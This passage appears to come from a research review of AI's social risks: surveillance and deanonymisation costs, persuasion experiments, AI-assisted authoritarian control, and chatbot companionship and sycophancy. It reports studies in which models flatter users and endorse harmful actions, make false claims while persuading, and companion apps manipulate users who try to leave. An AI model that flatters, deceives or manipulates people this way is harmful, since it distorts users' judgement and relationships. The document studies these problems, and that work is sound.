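The argument that a patient stranger could find the same information doesn't apply to agents that leak private email, because a stranger would never have had access to it. For anonymous posts, the main change is that more people become worth identifying. Most people were safe because nobody would spend hours identifying them, and that protection disappears if a government or company can search for everyone at a few dollars each.

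## Could AI help a government or movement watch and sway a population?

A government that can easily identify anyone might also watch everyone, change what they think and punish those who resist. Rulers have tried all of this without AI, but they needed a great many people to do it. The danger of AI here therefore depends largely on how much of that work it can take over.

### Surveillance without the staff

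Phones, payment systems and cameras already record a great deal about most people. Using those records has been harder because someone had to read the messages, listen to the calls, and notice that a name in one file and a nickname in another belonged to the same person.

If 50 million people in a country each spent ten minutes a day on the phone to one another, they would produce about 4.2 million hours of conversation a day. A government would need about 520,000 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to it all. Few governments could pay that many listeners or trust them all.

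Software relaxed this limit before language models existed, but keyword searches are crude. A search for "protest" finds football fans complaining about a referee and misses activists who call their march a picnic. A language model can take account of context. It can also answer open questions, such as who in a group chat seems to be organising the others, and link one person's accounts, as the deanonymisation experiments showed.

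Screening a population's messages could cost little. Li's attempts to identify interviewees cost at most 50 cents each, and at that price, checking 50 million people once would cost $25 million. This is only a rough guide, because screening messages is a different task and a government would want to repeat it.

Anthropic asks whether AI makes surveillance cheaper or more effective, and the question is still open. A cheaper system is not necessarily more effective, because it could make more mistakes. The company also asks whether AI will lead to larger firms with more reason to watch their workers. A good test of surveillance would give human analysts and a model the same records, with some known targets hidden among them. Researchers could then compare the cost of each target found and the number of innocent people flagged.

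### Half a million suspects

As with deanonymisation, even an accurate system flags mostly the wrong people when its targets are rare. Suppose a government screens 50 million people for 5,000 dissidents, using a system that flags 99% of the dissidents (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
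| Everyone else | 499,950 | 49,495,050 | 49,995,000 |
| Total | 504,900 | 49,495,100 | 50,000,000 |

The system flags about 505,000 people, and fewer than 1% of them are dissidents, so the list would be nearly useless to a court that required evidence against each person.

A repressive state might be happy with the list, because it leaves out 99% of the population but almost none of the dissidents, so the police know where to look. The state may also care little about the innocent people on it. It can refuse them passports or call them in for questioning without proving anything, which serves as a warning to everyone else. If nobody knows what the system looks for, people may avoid anything that could look suspicious.

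The state could also run a second check on the people it had flagged. If that check were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 9,900 people would still be flagged, half of them dissidents. But models tend to share errors, so a second model might wrongly flag many of the same people.

Even with screening, labour is still a limit. Questioning 505,000 people for an hour each would take 250 officers about a year. Automatic punishments, such as blocking a bank card, would avoid much of that work.

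### What makes a model persuasive

A ruler who could change people's minds would have less need to punish them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further toward the position than a control group did.

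Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%. The researchers used earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A movement with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

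Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added only 0.4 points. This suggests that secret files on citizens would do little to make a government's propaganda more persuasive.

The most persuasive settings also made models less accurate. For a 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help persuade people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended instead on the number of claims, and a model that has to make many may run short of true ones.

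A model used to mislead people can still change their beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a model had argued for the conspiracy. Instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened the increase in belief, later corrections reversed it, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. A government that ran its own model could remove both the instruction and the refusals.

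### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also moved people 5.9 points further than the canvassers, who raise money or support by talking to strangers.

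Speed and volume seem to explain most of this advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

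The models could also persuade people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizable effects on political behaviour.

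The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Why eight weeks of covert argument did so little

These experiments all put people in a conversation whose purpose was to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

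- one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- another had an unmodified chatbot
- a third had the unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

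Other evidence suggests that knowing what the chatbot is doing does not make people easier to persuade, and it would be surprising if it did. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which used AI to argue people out of conspiracy theories, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Removing the AI's facts was the only change that clearly made it less persuasive.

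A more likely explanation is attention. An open conversation keeps someone on one subject while the model presents its whole case. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and people who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet may rarely mention economic policy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. The results are therefore compatible, because models are good at persuading people who will listen to an argument, but few people set aside time for one in daily life.

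*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models instructed to argue for a side changed people's views, while ordinary informational chats had no measurable effect.

Election campaigns face the same problem. One firm told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that it had sent over 3 million AI-written texts before the 2026 US midterm elections and had about 35,000 conversations with voters. If each text went to a different person and every conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average shift among the people texted would be only about 0.12 points.

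AI can still save campaigns money. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods.

The midterms gave little sign of mass persuasion. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reported that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, yet the Democrats won easily. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from their own circles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world at all. That conclusion is too strong, because an election result can't show how people would have voted without the advertisements, and successful covert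 campaigns are the least likely to be discovered.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But a dictatorship could require schoolchildren to discuss the leader's ideas with a chatbot every week, and a sect could expect the same of its members. The 21-point result might then be the better estimate of the effect. Repetition might stop the effect from fading, but it might also bore people or teach them to give the expected answers. An experiment with paid volunteers can't settle which, because the volunteers are free to leave.

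### Do chatbots leave voters better informed?

Many people now ask chatbots about politics without anyone trying to persuade them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults taken just after the 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

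The researchers then had people look into subjects such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users finished 6% to 10% sooner. In another experiment, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing beliefs made no difference.

The tasks in this study differed from those in the persuasion experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. These participants were looking for information, and the study mainly measured whether they believed particular claims rather than whether they supported a policy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that it covered one country, one election, short sessions and only a few models.

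Other researchers have found disadvantages. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* describes an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India. Those who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true information from false. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, not specifically about politics. The results support the theory that people who read an AI summary learn less deeply than those who search for themselves, even when the core facts are the same.

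A chatbot with reliable sources may do better. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could use the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions.

These studies measured different things, so their findings don't contradict each other. Someone can learn several correct facts from a chatbot and still become too willing to believe its next false claim. The results also depend on who runs the chatbot. The companies behind GPT-4o and Claude were not trying to mislead British voters, but a government that controlled the only permitted chatbot could choose what the chatbot left out.

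### From influence to control

A government can control people without persuading them if they are afraid enough to obey, so the Frontier Red Team's proposed tests of models as tools of control would have to cover more than persuasion. The same Anthropic advertisement suggests looking for signs that models are helping to expand "movements that rely on social control". It doesn't define the phrase, which could cover a cult or an extremist group that watches its own members.

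To test a model's usefulness for control, researchers would have to measure several abilities:

- how well it finds dissenters in a large set of records, and how many innocent people it flags
- how well it keeps people obedient over months, including those who privately disagree
- how well it runs a system of rewards and punishments, such as deciding who gets a permit or a job
- how many loyal staff the operation still needs.

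Testers would also need a comparison group using ordinary software, as in an uplift study, because governments already have databases and cameras. The number of staff needed may be the most revealing result, because a model that persuaded nobody could still be dangerous if it let 500 officials do the work of 50,000.

Existing research covers parts of this question. The deanonymisation experiments measure how well models identify people, and the persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion and some behaviour. FORTRESS, the set of dangerous requests described earlier, tests whether models will help with political violence. None of this research measures obedience or fear, or shows how well these capabilities would work together.

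A realistic experiment would be unethical because it would involve intimidating real people. Researchers could use simulated citizens or volunteers who are free to leave, but neither would have reason to fear for themselves or their families. The results would probably be a better measure of a model's ability to run the bureaucracy than of how a frightened population would respond.

To find real movements that use models in this way, an AI company might look for accounts that ask a model to score members' loyalty, search their private messages for doubts, or write replies to people who want to leave. But many harmless organisations also track their members and try to keep them. If one customer in 10,000 ran an abusive movement, a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity would have the same problem as the police state's. Over 99% of the customers it flagged would be innocent, and they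 might include churches, sports clubs and sales teams, so a responsible company would have to investigate before it banned anyone. The company would also miss any movement that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Who would refuse?

Rulers need soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse, leak documents or work slowly. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu and joined the protesters, and he fled the capital the same day. A ruler who fears this may avoid giving extreme orders. If AI systems could do more of the watching, paperwork and eventually fighting, a ruler would need fewer people to cooperate, and the threat of refusal would restrain him less.

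A government using AI would still need people to make arrests and guard prisons, because language models can't do either and robots are far from replacing a police force. But it would need fewer people in the offices that choose whom to arrest, and officers who know only that a computer produced a name may find it easier to obey.

Another objection is that a ruler who uses AI may depend on new groups who can refuse to help, including engineers, cloud companies and model developers. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. This restraint is weaker if the ruler can switch to another supplier or an open-weight model. Being able to refuse also gives developers a good deal of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

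Developers could also train models to refuse illegal or repressive orders. A model might refuse more reliably than a clerk, because no one can threaten its salary or family. But a ruler whose staff refuse has to win over, frighten or replace many people, while whoever can retrain a model may be able to remove the refusal from every copy at once. According to the AI Security Institute, this is already cheap with open-weight models. A test of this safeguard should therefore measure both how often a model refuses and how much it would cost to make it obey an order it had refused.

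## What do chatbots do to people's relationships?

Many people talk to chatbots about their own lives. Some want advice about a quarrel with a friend, and others treat the chatbot itself as a friend. One worry is *emotional dependence*, relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that is hard to give up or that crowds out other relationships. Another is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or good advice. A sycophantic chatbot could damage a friendship even if the user never thinks of it as a companion.

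### How many people confide in chatbots?

The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of those users, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and only 5% a product designed for companionship (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). A safety test that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of this use. The true shares may be a little lower, because the respondents had signed up for a month-long chatbot trial and may have been keener on AI than most people.

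Estimates of how many American teenagers use chatbots for support or company vary widely. The Pew Research Center found that 12% turn to them for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers that also found 12%. But nearly a third of teenagers say they have serious conversations with AI instead of with people, according to a survey cited by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Kirk and colleagues mention reports that as many as 70% use AI companions. These figures could all be right, since chatting with a fictional character for fun is probably much more common than turning to a chatbot when upset.

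### What happens over a month of use

Lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots, so surveys can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

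The differences between these groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics finished slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own.

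Even these results are hard to interpret, because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. If longer use does harm, adjusting for time would hide some of the harm the voice caused.

The more worrying result is only a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more because of the breakup.

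Loneliness fell slightly over the month across the whole study, and so did time with other people. Since everyone had a chatbot, these changes could be due to holidays or the time of year.

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, that ranged from cold and formal to extremely warm. To do this, they identified a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with seeking a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or confiding in the user. They then added or subtracted this pattern. They randomly assigned one version to each of the 2,028 adults, who talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

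The table compares people who had the warm versions with people who had the cold ones. Most measures run from 0 to 100. The researchers measured health in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
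| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

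Warmer chatbots made people more attached but didn't make them noticeably better or worse off. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially if they had a warm version. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off.

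About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. The researchers estimated that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one would raise this share by 4.3 percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 users. For people who had a warm version and also discussed emotional subjects, the estimate was one extra person for every 11.

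The first of these estimates is borderline. The researchers tested only for an increase, and a test for a change in either direction would have put the result at the usual limit for significance. The pattern is also far from a diagnosis of addiction, since participants talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day and did so because the researchers asked them to.

People who discussed emotional subjects finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. To test whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group did about as well as these people, and the politics group did slightly better. This suggests that a month of emotional conversations did little good, rather than that it did harm. But this comparison is weaker than the others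 because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session and month-long studies.

Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which students with a companion app designed for wellbeing improved more than students without it. In another study, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal.

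A third study compared daily texting with a companion chatbot and with another student, assigned at random. Texting with the student reduced loneliness more. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Still, a person can introduce you to their friends, which a chatbot can't do. The trials also had different comparison groups, which explains some of the apparent conflict, since a companion chatbot can be better than watching YouTube alone but worse than a new friend.

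### What real conversations reveal

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with a chatbot by choice, rather than with one assigned to them in an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

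A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and also rated warning signs such as attachment and reliance. A user who checked in with the chatbot out of habit would count as mildly reliant, and one who said they couldn't get through the day without it as severely reliant. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and a model summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

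The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one, over 50 to 100 exchanges. A few came back to say they regretted it, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". In other conversations, the model called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, although it had only the user's account.

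Among the chats that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained its model to win users' approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. The share of rated chats with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be partly because the people giving ratings changed.

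The study probably misses a good deal, because the researchers looked at one conversation at a time and couldn't see whether someone came back every night or had stopped calling friends. They could detect regret only if the user returned to express it. The results for a companion app would probably look very different, since people use Claude heavily for work, with software alone making up about 40% of conversations.

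The ratings add more uncertainty. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but one level on the four-level scale separates moderate from severe. When severe cases are rarer than one in 1,000, a few such mistakes could considerably change the measured rate.

Outages are another way to study dependence, because they suddenly take the chatbot away. When Character.AI, a companion service, went down on 10 June 2025, posts on its Reddit forum rose to over 30 times their usual rate of about 33 an hour. The AI Security Institute found that many people who posted during outages described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

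These posts are good evidence that some people were badly upset, but not that most were. The forum had about 2.5 million members, and a surge of that size is roughly 1,000 posts an hour. Members who weren't upset had no reason to post. Some who posted may have been joking or exaggerating, as people do when any popular service fails.

### Testing a model for flattery

A month-long trial is too slow to repeat for every new model, so researchers also test how the models themselves behave. They send messages from imaginary users, or have another model play the user for several turns. People or a model then grade the replies. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each reply sought a relationship, from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost one point a year. The typical model from 2025 was closest to the moderately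 warm version that had produced the most attachment in the trial.

Sycophancy is easy to test on facts, because a tester can tell the model that Nice is the capital of France and see whether it agrees. Personal advice has no such answer key. Cheng and colleagues used human judgements instead, and tested 11 models on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, with answers from newspaper columnists or popular answers from Reddit for comparison
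- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases where readers had decided that they did
- 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as forging a former boss's signature.

In one example described by The Decoder, someone asks whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. A grader would count that as endorsing what the person did.

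Another model graded every reply in this way, and the researchers calculated

*endorsement rate* = *replies that endorse the action* / (*replies that endorse it* + *replies that don't*)

The researchers left out replies that took no clear position. The models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit disputes. The human rate for these was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts that readers condemned. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. On the general requests, they endorsed considerably more of the actions than human advisers, who endorsed 39%.

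The 47% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts only the replies that took a clear position. The typical model did so for about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it openly endorsed the harmful action in roughly a tenth of all its replies. Some of the other replies may have been neutral, and others may have encouraged the user less openly. The models are also old, and Reddit voters are not a perfect moral authority. But in the disputes, readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong, and a good adviser should rarely have told that person otherwise.

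AISI found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. A benchmark of neutral questions could underestimate how much the model flatters someone who is angry and sure they are right.

### Does flattery make people less willing to apologise?

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether flattery affects what people intend to do. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. They randomly gave each person either a chatbot that flattered about as much as commercial models did or one that did not.

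People who had talked to the flattering chatbot thought they were more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points, or about 10%, less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, with willingness to make up falling by 28% and 21%. The experiment with live conversations is a better guide to ordinary use because people know more about their own quarrels and have more at stake.

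Part of the 10% gap may come from the more critical chatbot, which could have made people readier to apologise than they would have been without any advice. If so, flattery did less harm than the comparison suggests. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and people who felt justified then might still apologise a few days later.

An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason for the effect. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider their point of view. Sycophancy could therefore be harmful even when everything the chatbot says is true, because a user can hear a fair account of their own feelings and nothing about anyone else's.

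A friendlier tone didn't significantly change these effects, so making a chatbot sound more formal probably wouldn't reduce them. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person didn't weaken them either.

In June 2026, AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The test questions reflect how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. Disclosure matters because a lonely person who believes they have met a human may make serious plans around the relationship. But Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a chatbot could pass such a test and still give advice that makes a quarrel worse.

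People also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that removed the flattery might therefore lose users to one that kept it. The problem is structural because companies are giving users the answers they prefer.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra features and advertising, so many of them profit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what happens when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran 200 of these conversations on each of six apps, and two people judged whether the companion's reply to each goodbye was manipulative.

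Five of the apps produced manipulative replies, in an average of 37.4% of cases: PolyBuzz in 59%, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none. Flourish is only one example, but it shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

The test doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might beg a user to stay because characters in romantic fiction do. Either way, the companies could have found the problem by running the same simple test.

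De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
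| A hint that Jessie had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that Jessie needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The hint made people curious, while the other replies kept them writing partly by making them angry. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, including one who reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

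A minute or so is little time to lose, and these people had no history with Jessie. The effect could be larger for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, or smaller if they have learned to ignore its pleas. In a final experiment, manipulative replies also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, which gives companies some reason to avoid them. A company that tracked only session length would see the longer sessions but not this reaction.

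### Character.AI

Character.AI let people create characters and publish them for others to talk to. It appeared in 2022 and was once worth over $1 billion, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, took his own life after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that she accused it of releasing a reckless product that had emotionally and sexually abused her son. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it, but the judge let the case go ahead. In 2025 Character.AI stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had rehired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits from several families.

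The settlements don't establish how much the chatbots contributed to the harm. The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues can't establish it either, because their participants were adults and because a few vulnerable people can be severely harmed even when the average effect is close to zero.

The trials also tested much lighter use than some chatbots get. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent less than 28 minutes. Character.AI's users spend an average of 120 minutes a day, according to a court filing by US states described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). A month of such light use is poor evidence about the effects of using a chatbot for two hours a day over several years.

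Despite all that attention, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. In early December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app and business with a bid worth about $32 million, including the $24.7 million in cash. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A judge still has to approve both deals, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

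The sale includes the chat histories of adult users. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that 42 state attorneys general objected. Users had told chatbots posing as therapists about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the company links each chat to a profile and an internet address. The states say the contract doesn't require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour requests to delete data. They also point out that the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed one day before Character.AI chose it.

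Character.AI replies that it is selling a platform to a company that will keep running it, and that existing users need their histories to continue their chats. It also says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. More than 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belong to people who gave an age under 18 when they registered. The buyer may still receive the data of children who claimed to be older.

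Emotional dependence creates a privacy risk. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were more comfortable sharing personal information with the warm versions of the chatbot than with the cold ones, and more comfortable still when they discussed emotional subjects. The features that make a companion comforting also give whoever owns the company a more intimate record of its users.

### A legitimate choice or a substitute for people?

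On one view, it is reasonable for an adult to want an AI companion. All of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had romantic relationships with AI, and most thought the relationship was good for them. One said her companion had calmed her during a breakdown before an exam. Another said hers had helped her feel more stable and take her medication regularly. On this view, outsiders who call such relationships unhealthy are imposing their own idea of a good life on people who may have few alternatives.

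Sharma and colleagues give this view some support. They don't treat attachment or deference as harmful in itself, and they note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. They ask instead whether people end up with false beliefs or act against their own values. By that standard, someone who knows that a companion is software, enjoys its company and still acts on their own values would not count as disempowered.

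But people's own accounts can't always show whether a companion was good for them. Another of the young adults stopped taking his medication and left therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. He may have recovered, or he may have given up treatment he still needed. People who are happy with an AI romance may also be more willing to talk to a researcher about it than people who regret one.

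The opposing view is that companion chatbots displace human relationships. A chatbot is always available, never has a bad day and doesn't need anything in return, so a person who gets used to it may find friends tiring. Kirk and colleagues think displacement describes their results better than addiction, because people became more attached without becoming healthier. The direct evidence for displacement is still weak. Heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial saw less of other people, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbot, so their use may not have been the cause.

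The disagreement depends partly on what the chatbot replaces. Even modest comfort is a gain for someone who would otherwise watch videos alone, but the same conversation may be a loss for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend, who also loses something. A better test would randomly give some people a companion chatbot and others none, follow them for a year, and count the hours each group spends with other people. It would need to include people who use the chatbot as heavily as Character.AI's customers do.

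It also matters whether the choice is really the user's own. The argument from free choice is weaker for a 14-year-old than for an adult, and weaker for an app that pleads with people when they try to leave. It is also weaker when the company can change the companion a user has chosen without giving them a say, as Replika did when it removed erotic role-play from its app. De Freitas and colleagues recall that some users reacted with something like grief.

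## Can a test before release predict harm that builds up afterwards?

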